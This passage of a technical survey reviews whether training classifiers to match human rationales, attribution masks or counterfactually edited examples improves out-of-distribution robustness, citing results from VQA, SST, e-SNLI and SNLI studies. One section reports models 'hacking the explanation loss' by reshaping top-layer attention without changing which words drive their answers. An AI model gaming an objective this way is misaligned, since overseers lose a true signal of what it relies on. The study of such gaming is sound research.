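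The result is stronger evidence against judging a model by its attribution map than against using the right regions. The heart mask was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The pneumonia overlaps were tiny for every method, so small differences between methods mean little. The direction of the X-rays can also change how the lungs look, and a mask around the lungs cannot remove a spurious feature inside them.

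The pneumonia test also has VQA-CP's problem. Ordinary training scored far below chance because the spurious correlation had reversed, so random guessing would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.50. GradMask did no better than chance, and shuffling the background did only slightly better. ActDiff and the adversarial method did clearly better, but the team had tuned all the methods on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test.

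The masks could also hurt performance when there was no spurious correlation to remove. In versions of the tasks without one, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

### Tests that require the relevant object

In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a good test of visual question answering (VQA) should be almost impossible to pass without using the relevant part of the image. They define correct VQA as requiring both good grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant objects, and correct reasoning about them. Under this definition, better grounding may not raise accuracy if the reasoning is poor, but a model with bad grounding should rarely answer correctly.

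They checked this by changing which objects a model could use and observing its answers. On VQA-CP, UpDn answered 36% of questions correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. Three other OOD tests, including two that Ying and colleagues created, had the same problem. Changing the priors made shortcuts less useful, but models could still answer many questions without the relevant objects.

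Reich and Schultz built a stricter test, GQA-AUG, by changing the content of the image. If the answer to a question was "cat", they replaced the cat in the model's input with a dog, a bird or another animal and changed the correct answer to match. This was easy because their models received a list of detected objects, with names, attributes and positions, instead of pixels. Four trained models now answered only 4% to 6% of questions correctly with bad grounding. But their total accuracy was just 14% to 21%, so these cases still made up between a fifth and two fifths of the correct answers.

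Accuracy rose to between 59% and 64% when Reich and Schultz corrected the object detector's mistakes about relevant objects in the training data. The priors in training stayed the same, so forgetting common answers cannot explain the gain. But the correction also trained the models to rely on the object list. A model trained on unreliable object names is likely to rely on them less, and in GQA-AUG the changed names are always right. On the original questions, where the detector still made mistakes, UpDn's accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%.

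### Models that write down locations

Some newer models write the coordinates of relevant objects as they reason about an image. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-annotation control on this technique. They trained an open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on worked solutions containing coordinates, and replaced a growing share of the coordinates with random ones.

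Accuracy on spatial reasoning and fine visual detail stayed about the same, even when all the training coordinates were random, because the model had stopped relying on them. Corrupting the coordinates it wrote while answering one set of spatial questions lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points after training on accurate coordinates, but by only 0.15 points after training on random ones. Counting accuracy, however, fell steadily as the share of random training coordinates rose.

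Yan and colleagues also compared training on solutions that included coordinates with training on solutions in words alone. Coordinates raised accuracy on two counting benchmarks, from 29.1% to 32.7% and from 7.7% to 10.3%, but made no significant difference on nine benchmarks of spatial reasoning and visual detail. After further reinforcement learning, the model with coordinates did significantly worse on three of those nine.

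Their explanation is that coordinates help when an object is hard to identify in words. On a task that required following one of several tangled wires, a model trained to write coordinates scored 69.3%, compared with 24.4% for one trained to reason in words. When the team added text labels to the pictures, reasoning in words did better. The coordinates seem to help partly by letting the model keep track of what it has already examined, which is a different benefit from avoiding a spurious feature.

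Most of these experiments did not test robustness to a distribution shift. The closest test was BrickVision, a set of 1,000 questions about piles of toy bricks. Yan and colleagues trained another open model on plain computer-drawn scenes and tested it on restyled versions. The model scored 82.9% with coordinates and 61.2% with words alone. The restyling changed how the bricks looked but did not reverse any known spurious correlation.

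## Whether text classifiers gain from human rationales

Researchers have tried the same idea on text by training a classifier so that its attributions match the words people consider relevant, then testing it on text from another source. Most of these experiments use small language models, about the size of BERT, to classify reviews or pairs of sentences.

### Matching the marked words

The usual training set for reviews is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film review snippets labelled positive or negative. Annotators also rated the sentiment of every phrase in each snippet, but they did not mark which words justified the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) derives rationales from these ratings by including a phrase if its rating is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it.

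One positive snippet contains the words "While surprisingly sincere, this average little story is adorned with some awesome action photography". The rule marks "surprisingly", "sincere" and "awesome". A typical method then trains the classifier to minimize

L = L_task + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − eᵢ|

where L_task is the usual classification loss, n is the number of words, aᵢ is the model's attribution for word i and eᵢ is the target. The second term is the explanation loss, and λ sets its weight. The targets add up to 1, so each of the three marked words has a target of 1/3 and the other eleven have a target of 0. If the model gives each marked word an attribution of 0.10 and spreads the remaining 0.70 over the others, the explanation loss is 0.10. If it gives each marked word 0.30, the loss falls to 0.014.

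This loss lowers the attributions of irrelevant inputs, as Ross and colleagues' penalty does, but it also raises those of relevant inputs. It also pushes the attributions of all the marked words toward the same value. The trained classifier can process new text without rationales.

Many researchers use attention weights as the attribution. The classifiers are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer updates the representation of every word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions set by the attention weights. A summary token at the start of the text is updated the same way, and the classifier bases its answer on that token's final representation. Top-layer attention is the summary token's attention weight on each word in the last layer.

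Rationales for language inference come from e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators explained why one sentence did or did not follow from another. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes how to use both their highlights and their written explanations. With the written explanations, an input word counts as relevant if it also appears in the explanation, unless it is a very common word such as "the".

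### ER-Test

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared several versions of this training. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews and much longer film reviews. They also trained language inference models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and an average F1 score for MNLI.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
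|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 46.2% |
| Gradients, absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 52.4% |
| Gradients, order only | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 55.3% |
| Attention, squared error | 94.7% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 95.8% | 48.6% |

The gradient versions multiply each input by its gradient to get an attribution. "Order only" requires marked words to have higher attributions than unmarked ones, without setting exact targets. It did best on MNLI but worst on reviews.

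In-distribution accuracy on SST hardly changed, while the best versions raised OOD accuracy on every set of reviews. Joshi and colleagues also tested contrast sets, in which people had edited real examples to change their meaning. The edits lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for the ordinary sentiment classifier and by 1.3 points for the version using gradients and absolute error. Starting from 1,000 labelled snippets, half an hour spent marking rationales improved OOD accuracy about as much as 24 hours spent labelling new snippets.

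These gains are uncertain because Joshi and colleagues trained each classifier only three times. The ordinary classifier's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, about as large as the biggest gain. Adding rationales to more training snippets did not reliably raise accuracy. On the same reviews, accuracy was 92.4% when a random 5% of the snippets had rationales, 89.8% when 50% did, and 95.5% when all did.

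Joshi and colleagues also replaced the sentence-by-sentence rationales with a dictionary of sentiment words and marked every word that appeared in it. In that comparison, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the dictionary and 94.8% with the original rationales. The dictionary also did slightly better on the other two sets of reviews, but worse on contrast sets and artificial test sentences. Improvement on new datasets apparently did not require judgements about individual sentences. This result does not show that the content of the rationales was irrelevant, because a dictionary still identifies which words matter.

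*REFER* (2023) reports less favourable results for language inference. Adding an explanation loss during training on e-SNLI lowered accuracy on MNLI from 74.7% to 74.1% and on HANS from 67.1% to 66.1%, but raised it on e-MNLI from 76% to 78%. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to expose the word-overlap shortcut, so any benefit from better reasons should show up there. The rationales the model selected on HANS did become more faithful by one measure, comprehensiveness, which rose from 0.27 to 0.32.

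### Better attention maps without different reasons

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether training classifiers to match human rationales makes them rely more on the words humans marked. They trained classifiers so that the attributions from one method matched the rationales, then examined the classifiers with other attribution methods. They used 6,920 SST snippets and trained each version 15 times.

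Ferreira and colleagues guided three kinds of attribution. Top-layer attention describes only one layer, while attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and input-times-gradient cover the whole network. The team used two more methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking. DecompX follows each word's contribution through every component of the network. These two methods did best when the team tested faithfulness by deleting words.

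In the table, "match" is the percent chance that a marked word has a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 50. The last three columns are F1 scores averaged over positive and negative reviews. "Joint" training adds the explanation loss to the usual loss. "Constrained" training, described below, forces the explanation loss to be low.

| Training | Attention match | Rollout match | DecompX match | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp |
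|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

Joint training with attention raised the score on long film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1 and more than doubled the match between attention and human rationales. The match hardly changed when measured with rollout, DecompX or input-times-gradient (50.7 to 50.6 for the last), though it rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with ALTI. When Ferreira and colleagues examined the layers separately, the match had improved only in the top one.

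The training changed the model's explanations, but there is little evidence that it changed which words determined the answer. We therefore can't infer that a model relies on core features because its explanations match human rationales.

Joint training with rollout fails at an even earlier step, because it raised the match between the model's explanations and the rationales by less than one point. Yet the score on long film reviews rose by 1.7 points, almost as much as with attention. If both gains are real, something other than greater reliance on the marked words probably produced them.

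The gain from attention on long film reviews is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The gain on Yelp is smaller but more consistent, at about 2.4 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues observe that much of the average improvement came from having fewer runs with very poor OOD scores, so the added loss may stabilize training. The team also tuned each version separately, so the training settings differed. Joint training with attention used a lower learning rate than ordinary training, and joint training with rollout ran for 15 passes through the data instead of 25. The experiment did not test random rationales, the control that showed HINT and SCR did not need human regions for their gains.

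### How a model can satisfy the loss in its top layer

A transformer's top layer receives a representation at each word's position that also contains information from other words. A high attention weight on the position of "awesome" therefore does not mean that the answer depends on "awesome".

Suppose a classifier has learned that "photography" usually appears in positive reviews. In a lower layer, the position of "awesome" gives 90% of its attention to "photography" and 10% to itself. In the top layer, the summary token gives all its attention to the position of "awesome". The top-layer weights, 1 for "awesome" and 0 for "photography", then look like a good explanation even though much of the information that reaches the summary token came from "photography".

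Attention rollout can detect this route because it follows the weights back through the layers:

Rₗ = (½Aₗ + ½I) · Rₗ₋₁

Aₗ contains the attention weights of layer l, and Rₗ the combined weights up to that layer. The identity matrix I represents the direct path by which each position keeps its previous representation. If the summary token attends only to itself in the lower layer, the combined weights are 0.275 for "awesome", 0.225 for "photography" and 0.5 for the summary token. Training has to change the lower layer as well to remove the weight on "photography".

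Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the explanation loss, meaning that the model lowers the loss without making the change the loss was meant to produce. This requires no intention to deceive, because changing attention in one layer is an easier way to reduce the loss than changing how the whole network processes a review.

Researchers still use attention guidance for detecting hate speech. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a comprehensiveness score of 0.417 for a guided classifier, so the words with high attention mattered to its answers. However, a different classifier scored better with another attribution method. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares several versions of attention guidance for the same task using one random seed. A single run would be weak evidence for OOD comparisons like Ferreira and colleagues',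 where scores on long film reviews had standard deviations of several points.

### Forcing the explanations to match

Joint training lets the model accept a high explanation loss if that helps it classify the training examples. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also tried a constrained version:

minimize L_task, subject to L_expl ≤ b

They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then set the limit b close to that value. The constrained method adjusts the weight on the explanation loss during training until the loss is within b, so the model has to match the rationales that closely even when doing so makes classification harder.

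Constraining top-layer attention raised its match with human rationales to 87.6 but still left the match for rollout and DecompX almost unchanged. The out-of-distribution gain disappeared, with a score of 90.6 on long film reviews. If a better attention match had caused the earlier gain, improving the match further should not have removed it.

Constraining rollout changed what the classifier relied on. Attributions from all six methods matched the rationales more closely, with DecompX's match rising from 57.5 to 81.3. But scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four sets of OOD reviews. This counts against the last step of the argument, that a model relying more on core features will be more accurate on OOD data.

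The evidence against that step is weaker than the evidence against using attention maps as proof of reliance. The constrained classifier's in-distribution score fell by 3.3 points, more than any of its OOD scores did. It became a worse sentiment classifier in general, and the gap between its in-distribution and OOD scores did not widen. The marked words could still be more reliable than the rest of the text under a distribution shift but contain too little information for an accurate prediction.

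The change in reliance also carried over poorly to long film reviews, where the top-layer attention match rose only from 70.0 to 71.1 and the input-times-gradient match from 58.1 to 59.3. A lower score on those reviews is therefore weak evidence about the effect of relying on the right words. The change carried over better to 50 Yelp reviews for which Ferreira and colleagues had prepared rationales. On these, the attention match rose from 51.9 to 67.2 and the input-times-gradient match from 51.5 to 58.8.

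Constraining input-times-gradient lowered the score on long film reviews to 75.8, but with a standard deviation of 15 points. Only about one run in three reduced both losses, so this result mainly shows that the training was unstable.

Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual runs. Runs with more plausible attributions did not reliably have higher OOD scores, even when they measured plausibility on the OOD reviews. In-distribution accuracy did not predict OOD scores either. Developers therefore could not have used either measure to choose the run that would do best on new reviews.

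### Whether the rationales were incomplete or the constraint too strict

Defenders of this training could reply that the constrained classifiers failed because they had to ignore useful words. Carton's rule is supposed to include every phrase with strong sentiment, but other words can also be relevant evidence. In the snippet about action photography, "average" is a criticism and "while" signals a contrast, yet the rule marks neither, so the constraint pushes the attributions of both words towards zero.

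Carton and colleagues found that a classifier trained on full SST snippets became less accurate when it was given only the words marked as human rationales. Training on the marked words alone did not produce a better classifier than training on the full text. But restricting the text to human rationales improved accuracy for longer film reviews and some reading tasks. SST's rationales are therefore an especially poor choice for testing whether a model should depend almost entirely on what people mark.

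In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) examined how complete a rationale has to be, using MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages. A classifier trained on full passages was 68% accurate, but 74% accurate when it saw only the sentences people had marked. This advantage disappeared when the team randomly deleted about 40% of the marked words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less.

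They then loosened the training by giving a larger penalty for missing a marked word, selecting whole sentences, or labelling words as important without hiding the rest. The table compares the best combination of these changes with a strict version, in which the classifier receives only the words that another part of the model selects.

| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
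| Strict rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best loose version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The gains over ordinary training were statistically significant on MultiRC and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but not on e-SNLI. They may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the team chose the best of 72 versions on the first two datasets and of 36 on the third. Still, the strict version did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, which supports the objection to strict targets. All these tests were in-distribution, so they cannot show whether loose guidance improves robustness.

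Loosening the target does not always help on OOD data. Joshi and colleagues' order-only loss, also a loose target, did well on MNLI but lowered accuracy on long film reviews by 5.3 points compared with ordinary training.

The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the constrained experiment. Forcing a model to rely almost entirely on incomplete rationales hurts it, but relying on them somewhat more might help. The objection does not support the claim that human rationales produced the gains from joint training, because joint training improved OOD scores with little sign that the model relied more on the marked words.

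### Sufficiency and other tasks

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency could identify, before training, which rationales would be most useful. They defined sufficiency as the model's confidence in the correct answer on the full text minus its confidence on the rationale alone. A score near zero means that the rest of the text adds little, so the rationale should contain most of the useful information. Kamp and colleagues expected such rationales to help most in training.

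The study trained four small language models on six datasets, guiding top-layer attention towards the human rationales and repeating each run three times. Several datasets had more than one version, which made 14 tasks. Guidance raised the average score on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model.

In the OOD test, the classifier had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The training and test sentences covered different topics. The rationale was the part of the sentence that made the argument, so it was closely tied to the correct answer.

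| Model | F1 on new topics, ordinary training | Change with guidance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.2% | +14% | +10% to +18% |
| Pythia | 71.2% | −7% | −17% to +5% |
| ModernBERT | 70.2% | −3% | −7% to +2% |
| GPT-Neo | 67.4% | −3% | −9% to +1% |

The changes are relative to each model's score under ordinary training. BERT's score rose to about 79%, close to the 81% that ordinary training gave on familiar topics. This large improvement appeared mainly under a distribution shift, as expected if learning better reasons makes a model more robust. But the other three models did slightly worse on average. The intervals come from only three runs, and Kamp and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

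BERT's gain also does not show that it relied more on the argument itself, since the training guided only top-layer attention. If this guidance had taught models to answer from the rationales, their confidence should have changed less than before when they saw only the rationale. Across the tasks, Kamp and colleagues found no such reduction for BERT or Pythia. The models' sufficiency scores, which measure this change in confidence, moved further from zero or became more variable.

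Sufficiency did not predict which datasets would benefit. The correlation for BERT was in the expected direction, at −0.49, but with six datasets it was far from statistically significant. For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

For individual examples, models often tended to answer correctly when the sufficiency score was high, meaning that the text outside the rationale had contributed a lot. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite. The pattern is partly a result of how the score is calculated. In a task with two answers, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so its answer must be right. Likewise, a score below −0.5 guarantees a wrong answer. The score therefore reflects both how useful the rationale is and how well the model already handles the example.

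Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining rationales when several people had annotated the same hateful or offensive post. One included every word that any annotator had marked, and the other included only words that all of them had marked. The larger set gave a bigger relative gain for three of the four models, including 22% compared with 14% for ModernBERT, and they conclude that disputed words are worth including. However, the baseline classifiers, which used no rationales, also scored differently in the two comparisons. When guided by rationales, ModernBERT scored about 61% with the larger set and 62% with the smaller one, and Pythia scored about 62% and 64%. The larger relative gains thus came from lower baseline scores and are not good evidence that more complete rationales produce better classifiers.

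## Training on minimally edited counterexamples

Counterfactually augmented data pairs ordinary training examples with copies that someone has edited as little as possible to change the correct label. A classifier trains on both versions in the usual way. Marking the word "worst" in a film review shows that the word matters, but editing the review can also show which label the word supports. Training on edited copies needs no attributions, so a model cannot meet the training objective by changing its attention map alone.

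One negative review contained the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. An editor made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. The words "scenes", "sports" and "movie" now appear once with each label. Any rule that uses only the unchanged text assigns both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one right.

Suppose that 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative. If editors reverse the sentiment of every review but leave "horror" in place, half of the original and edited reviews containing the word are negative, and it loses its weight, as a spurious cue does in a balanced dataset. The editors don't have to know that "horror" is spurious, whereas masks and group labels require someone to identify the irrelevant features.

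### Edited film reviews

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers to edit reviews through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked each worker to make a review fit the opposite label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The team read all the results, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version of each review at random. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The final dataset had 2,440 pairs, of which 1,707 were for training.

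The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and edited test reviews. The SVM is a simple classifier, and here its only inputs were word frequencies.

| Training data | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
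| Both versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews was no better than chance on edited ones. It had given large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which editors left in place. Those words lost their influence when the SVM was trained on both versions. BERT did much better on the edited reviews, perhaps because it had been pretrained on a large amount of other text.

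High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence of robustness, since the training data included edits by the same pool of workers. BERT could also distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. A model that detected the edits could still use the word "horror" to predict sentiment, with the association reversed for edited reviews.

Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on either the pairs or the same number of original reviews, then tested them on three new sources. Classifiers trained on the pairs did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts. These test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, so part of the gain could have come from a change in how often the classifiers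 answered "positive". In a later study by some of the same researchers, which used balanced test sets, classifiers trained on the pairs did better in all 12 comparisons, though most of the gains were smaller.

### Replacing words with noise

That later study, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), tested whether the words that editors change behave like causes of the label. It starts from a simple model with two features:

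x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃

Here x₁ affects the outcome y, while x₂ is correlated with y only because x₁ and x₂ share the cause z. Suppose z and each u are independent and have variance 1. A linear regression that measures x₁ exactly gives it a weight of 1 and gives x₂ a weight of 0. If the measurement of x₁ contains random error with variance v, the weights become

3/(3 + 2v) for x₁ and v/(3 + 2v) for x₂

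because x₂ now helps to estimate the true value of x₁. At v = 3, both weights are 1/3. Adding the same amount of error to x₂ changes them to 0.375 and 0.125, so the regression relies mainly on x₁ again.

If edited words behave like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on text from new sources. Replacing the other words should reduce accuracy on such text less, or even improve it. Kaushik and colleagues tried both. They used the words that editors had changed and, for another set of film reviews, the words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all the words of one kind. Longformer is a transformer designed for long texts.

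| Classifier and marks | Marked words replaced, film reviews | Marked words replaced, Yelp | Other words replaced, film reviews | Other words replaced, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| SVM, highlighted words | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlighted words | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

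The first row, for the SVM, is the most informative. On film reviews, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the rest of the text, so the two were about equally useful there. On Yelp, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy sharply, while replacing the rest did not lower it. Yelp accuracy rose in only two of the four cases, but replacing the rest always left it higher than replacing the edited words did.

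Words selected using a model's attention weights or gradients did not show the predicted pattern, which is evidence that the human choices contained extra information, but that information need not be about what causes the label. Editors often changed general words of praise or criticism, such as "great" and "bad", which also appear in restaurant reviews. Much of the remaining text was about films and could not have helped on Yelp, whatever its relation to the label.

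The study found a similar difference in language inference. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when random words replaced the marked ones, and to 70.8% when they replaced the unmarked ones. This comparison is less fair, because the team used only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of these pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing the marked words changed more of the text.

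### Comparison with the same amount of ordinary data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had also collected edits for language inference, starting from about 1,700 sentence pairs in SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset. Workers rewrote the premise of each pair to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same for the hypothesis. Together with the originals, the edited pairs made a training set of about 8,300.

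The edits weakened one known shortcut in SNLI, which is that crowdworkers' habits let a model guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. A network that saw only hypotheses reached 60% accuracy after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. It reached 44% after training on the edited set, where the same hypothesis appears with premises that give it different labels. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

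Weakening this shortcut did not make models more accurate on new data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared three training sets for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT: the 8,300 originals and edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, which draws on more varied writing, models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

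Models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on either alternative on a test that added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase does not affect the right answer, but it contains a negation, which models often treat as a sign of contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened this association.

They also found less variety in the edited set. It contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because five versions of one example share most of their words. Since other research had found that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, they saw no obvious value in crowdsourcing edits for training under existing procedures.

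### When editors change only one core feature

An edit breaks the link between the label and every feature left unchanged, including core features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore it.

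A small example shows when this matters. Suppose that a model receives three cues that are independent given the label:

- Whether the verbs agree, which indicates the right label 70% of the time.
- Whether the numbers agree, which does so 90% of the time.
- A spurious cue, which does so 95% of the time in training.

With ordinary data, the best weights are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for the verb, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the number and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the spurious cue. Suppose editors add a copy of each example, reversing only the verb cue and the label. The number cue is right in 90% of the originals but 10% of the edited copies, which averages to 50%. Its weight becomes zero, as does the spurious cue's, so the model uses only the verb.

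The table shows accuracy after the spurious cue reverses, going from right 95% of the time in training to right 5% of the time. The middle column shows the same calculation for a weaker cue, which goes from 75% to 25%.

| Training data | Weaker spurious cue | Stronger spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 90% | 65% |
| Pairs with only the verb edited | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs with verb and number edited | 90% | 90% |

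Incomplete edits improve performance by 5 points when the spurious cue is strong, but lower it by 20 points when the cue is weak. With a weak cue, the ordinary model already relied on the number, and training on the edits made it stop doing so.

Joshi and He analyse a similar model with continuous features in which core and spurious features are equally strong overall. They calculate that incomplete edits do more harm than good if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the core signal. Their proof leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited core features, and including it lowers the threshold to 50%.

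They then tested the idea on real sentence pairs. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on either 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, or 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column of the table is a test set made with one type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
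| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions raised accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other types shown. Some of this harm depended on which examples the team drew. When they repeated the experiment with five random samples, training on replaced words or replaced phrases beat ordinary data on all six types of test edit. Training on insertions still did worse than ordinary data on four of the six. On negation, for example, it scored 58%, compared with 67% for ordinary data. Training on edits can therefore suppress a model's use of other core features, but it doesn't always.

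Increasing the variety of edits helped more reliably. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose when they used more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits of the existing types helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data overtook it as both sets grew. Stronger models also seemed to benefit less from edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with them and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

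Editors' habits can also add spurious features. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation of their negation result. The edits also strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment. On the HANS examples where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment, models scored below 10% whether or not they were trained on edits.

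Film reviews may have worked better because editors changed more of the text that determines the label. A review usually expresses its verdict several times, and reversing it means changing most of those expressions. Editors also differed in what they changed. When two of them edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that at least one of them changed.

### Recovering the features that editors left unchanged

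Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited core features myopia. Their method, ECF (for "extract more complete causal features"), tries to correct it without collecting new edits. It minimizes

L = L_P + α · L_IRM + β · L_OCD

where L_P is the usual prediction loss, and α and β set the strength of the two additions. L_IRM treats the originals and the edited copies as two separate environments. It is small when the same final classifier is the best one for both, which should favour features with a stable relation to the label. L_OCD compares the network's internal representations of the two versions of an example. It ignores the part of each representation that determines the answer and penalizes differences in the rest, which should contain the features that the editor left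 alone.

The table gives average accuracy on three outside sources for sentiment and on MNLI for inference.

| Training | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.4% | 90.3% | 54.3% | 67.9% |
| Originals and edits | 88.4% | 91.6% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Originals and edits with ECF | 90.1% | 93.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The first row used less data than the other two, so ECF's contribution is the difference between the last two rows, which is 1.2 to 1.7 points. This gain is small enough to depend on the baseline. In a shorter version of the paper, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), BERT trained on edits without ECF averaged 89.0% on sentiment. The average with ECF was 90.1% in both versions, so the gain in the shorter one was 1.1 points instead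 of 1.7.

The explanation also has a problem. In the example with verbs and numbers, the number cue is right 90% of the time in the originals and 10% in the edited copies, while the spurious cue goes from 95% to 5%. Both cues reverse, so a method that looks for a stable relation to the label would reject both. The pairs contain no information that could identify the number as the core feature. If ECF's gains are real, they may come from a compromise between the two datasets, or from what the language model had already learned elsewhere.

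Fan and colleagues give examples of errors that ECF might correct. In one, a model trained on edits gave a negative label to a review that began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". Editors mostly change individual words, so a model can learn little from their edits about how "but" affects the balance of a sentence. ECF classified this review correctly, though the review was one of only five that the team selected as illustrations.

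Adding plenty of ordinary data is a simpler remedy. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits of a single type, and accuracy across all types of test edit was 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary data alone. The ordinary examples kept the core features that weren't edited useful for predicting the label.

### Edits by language models

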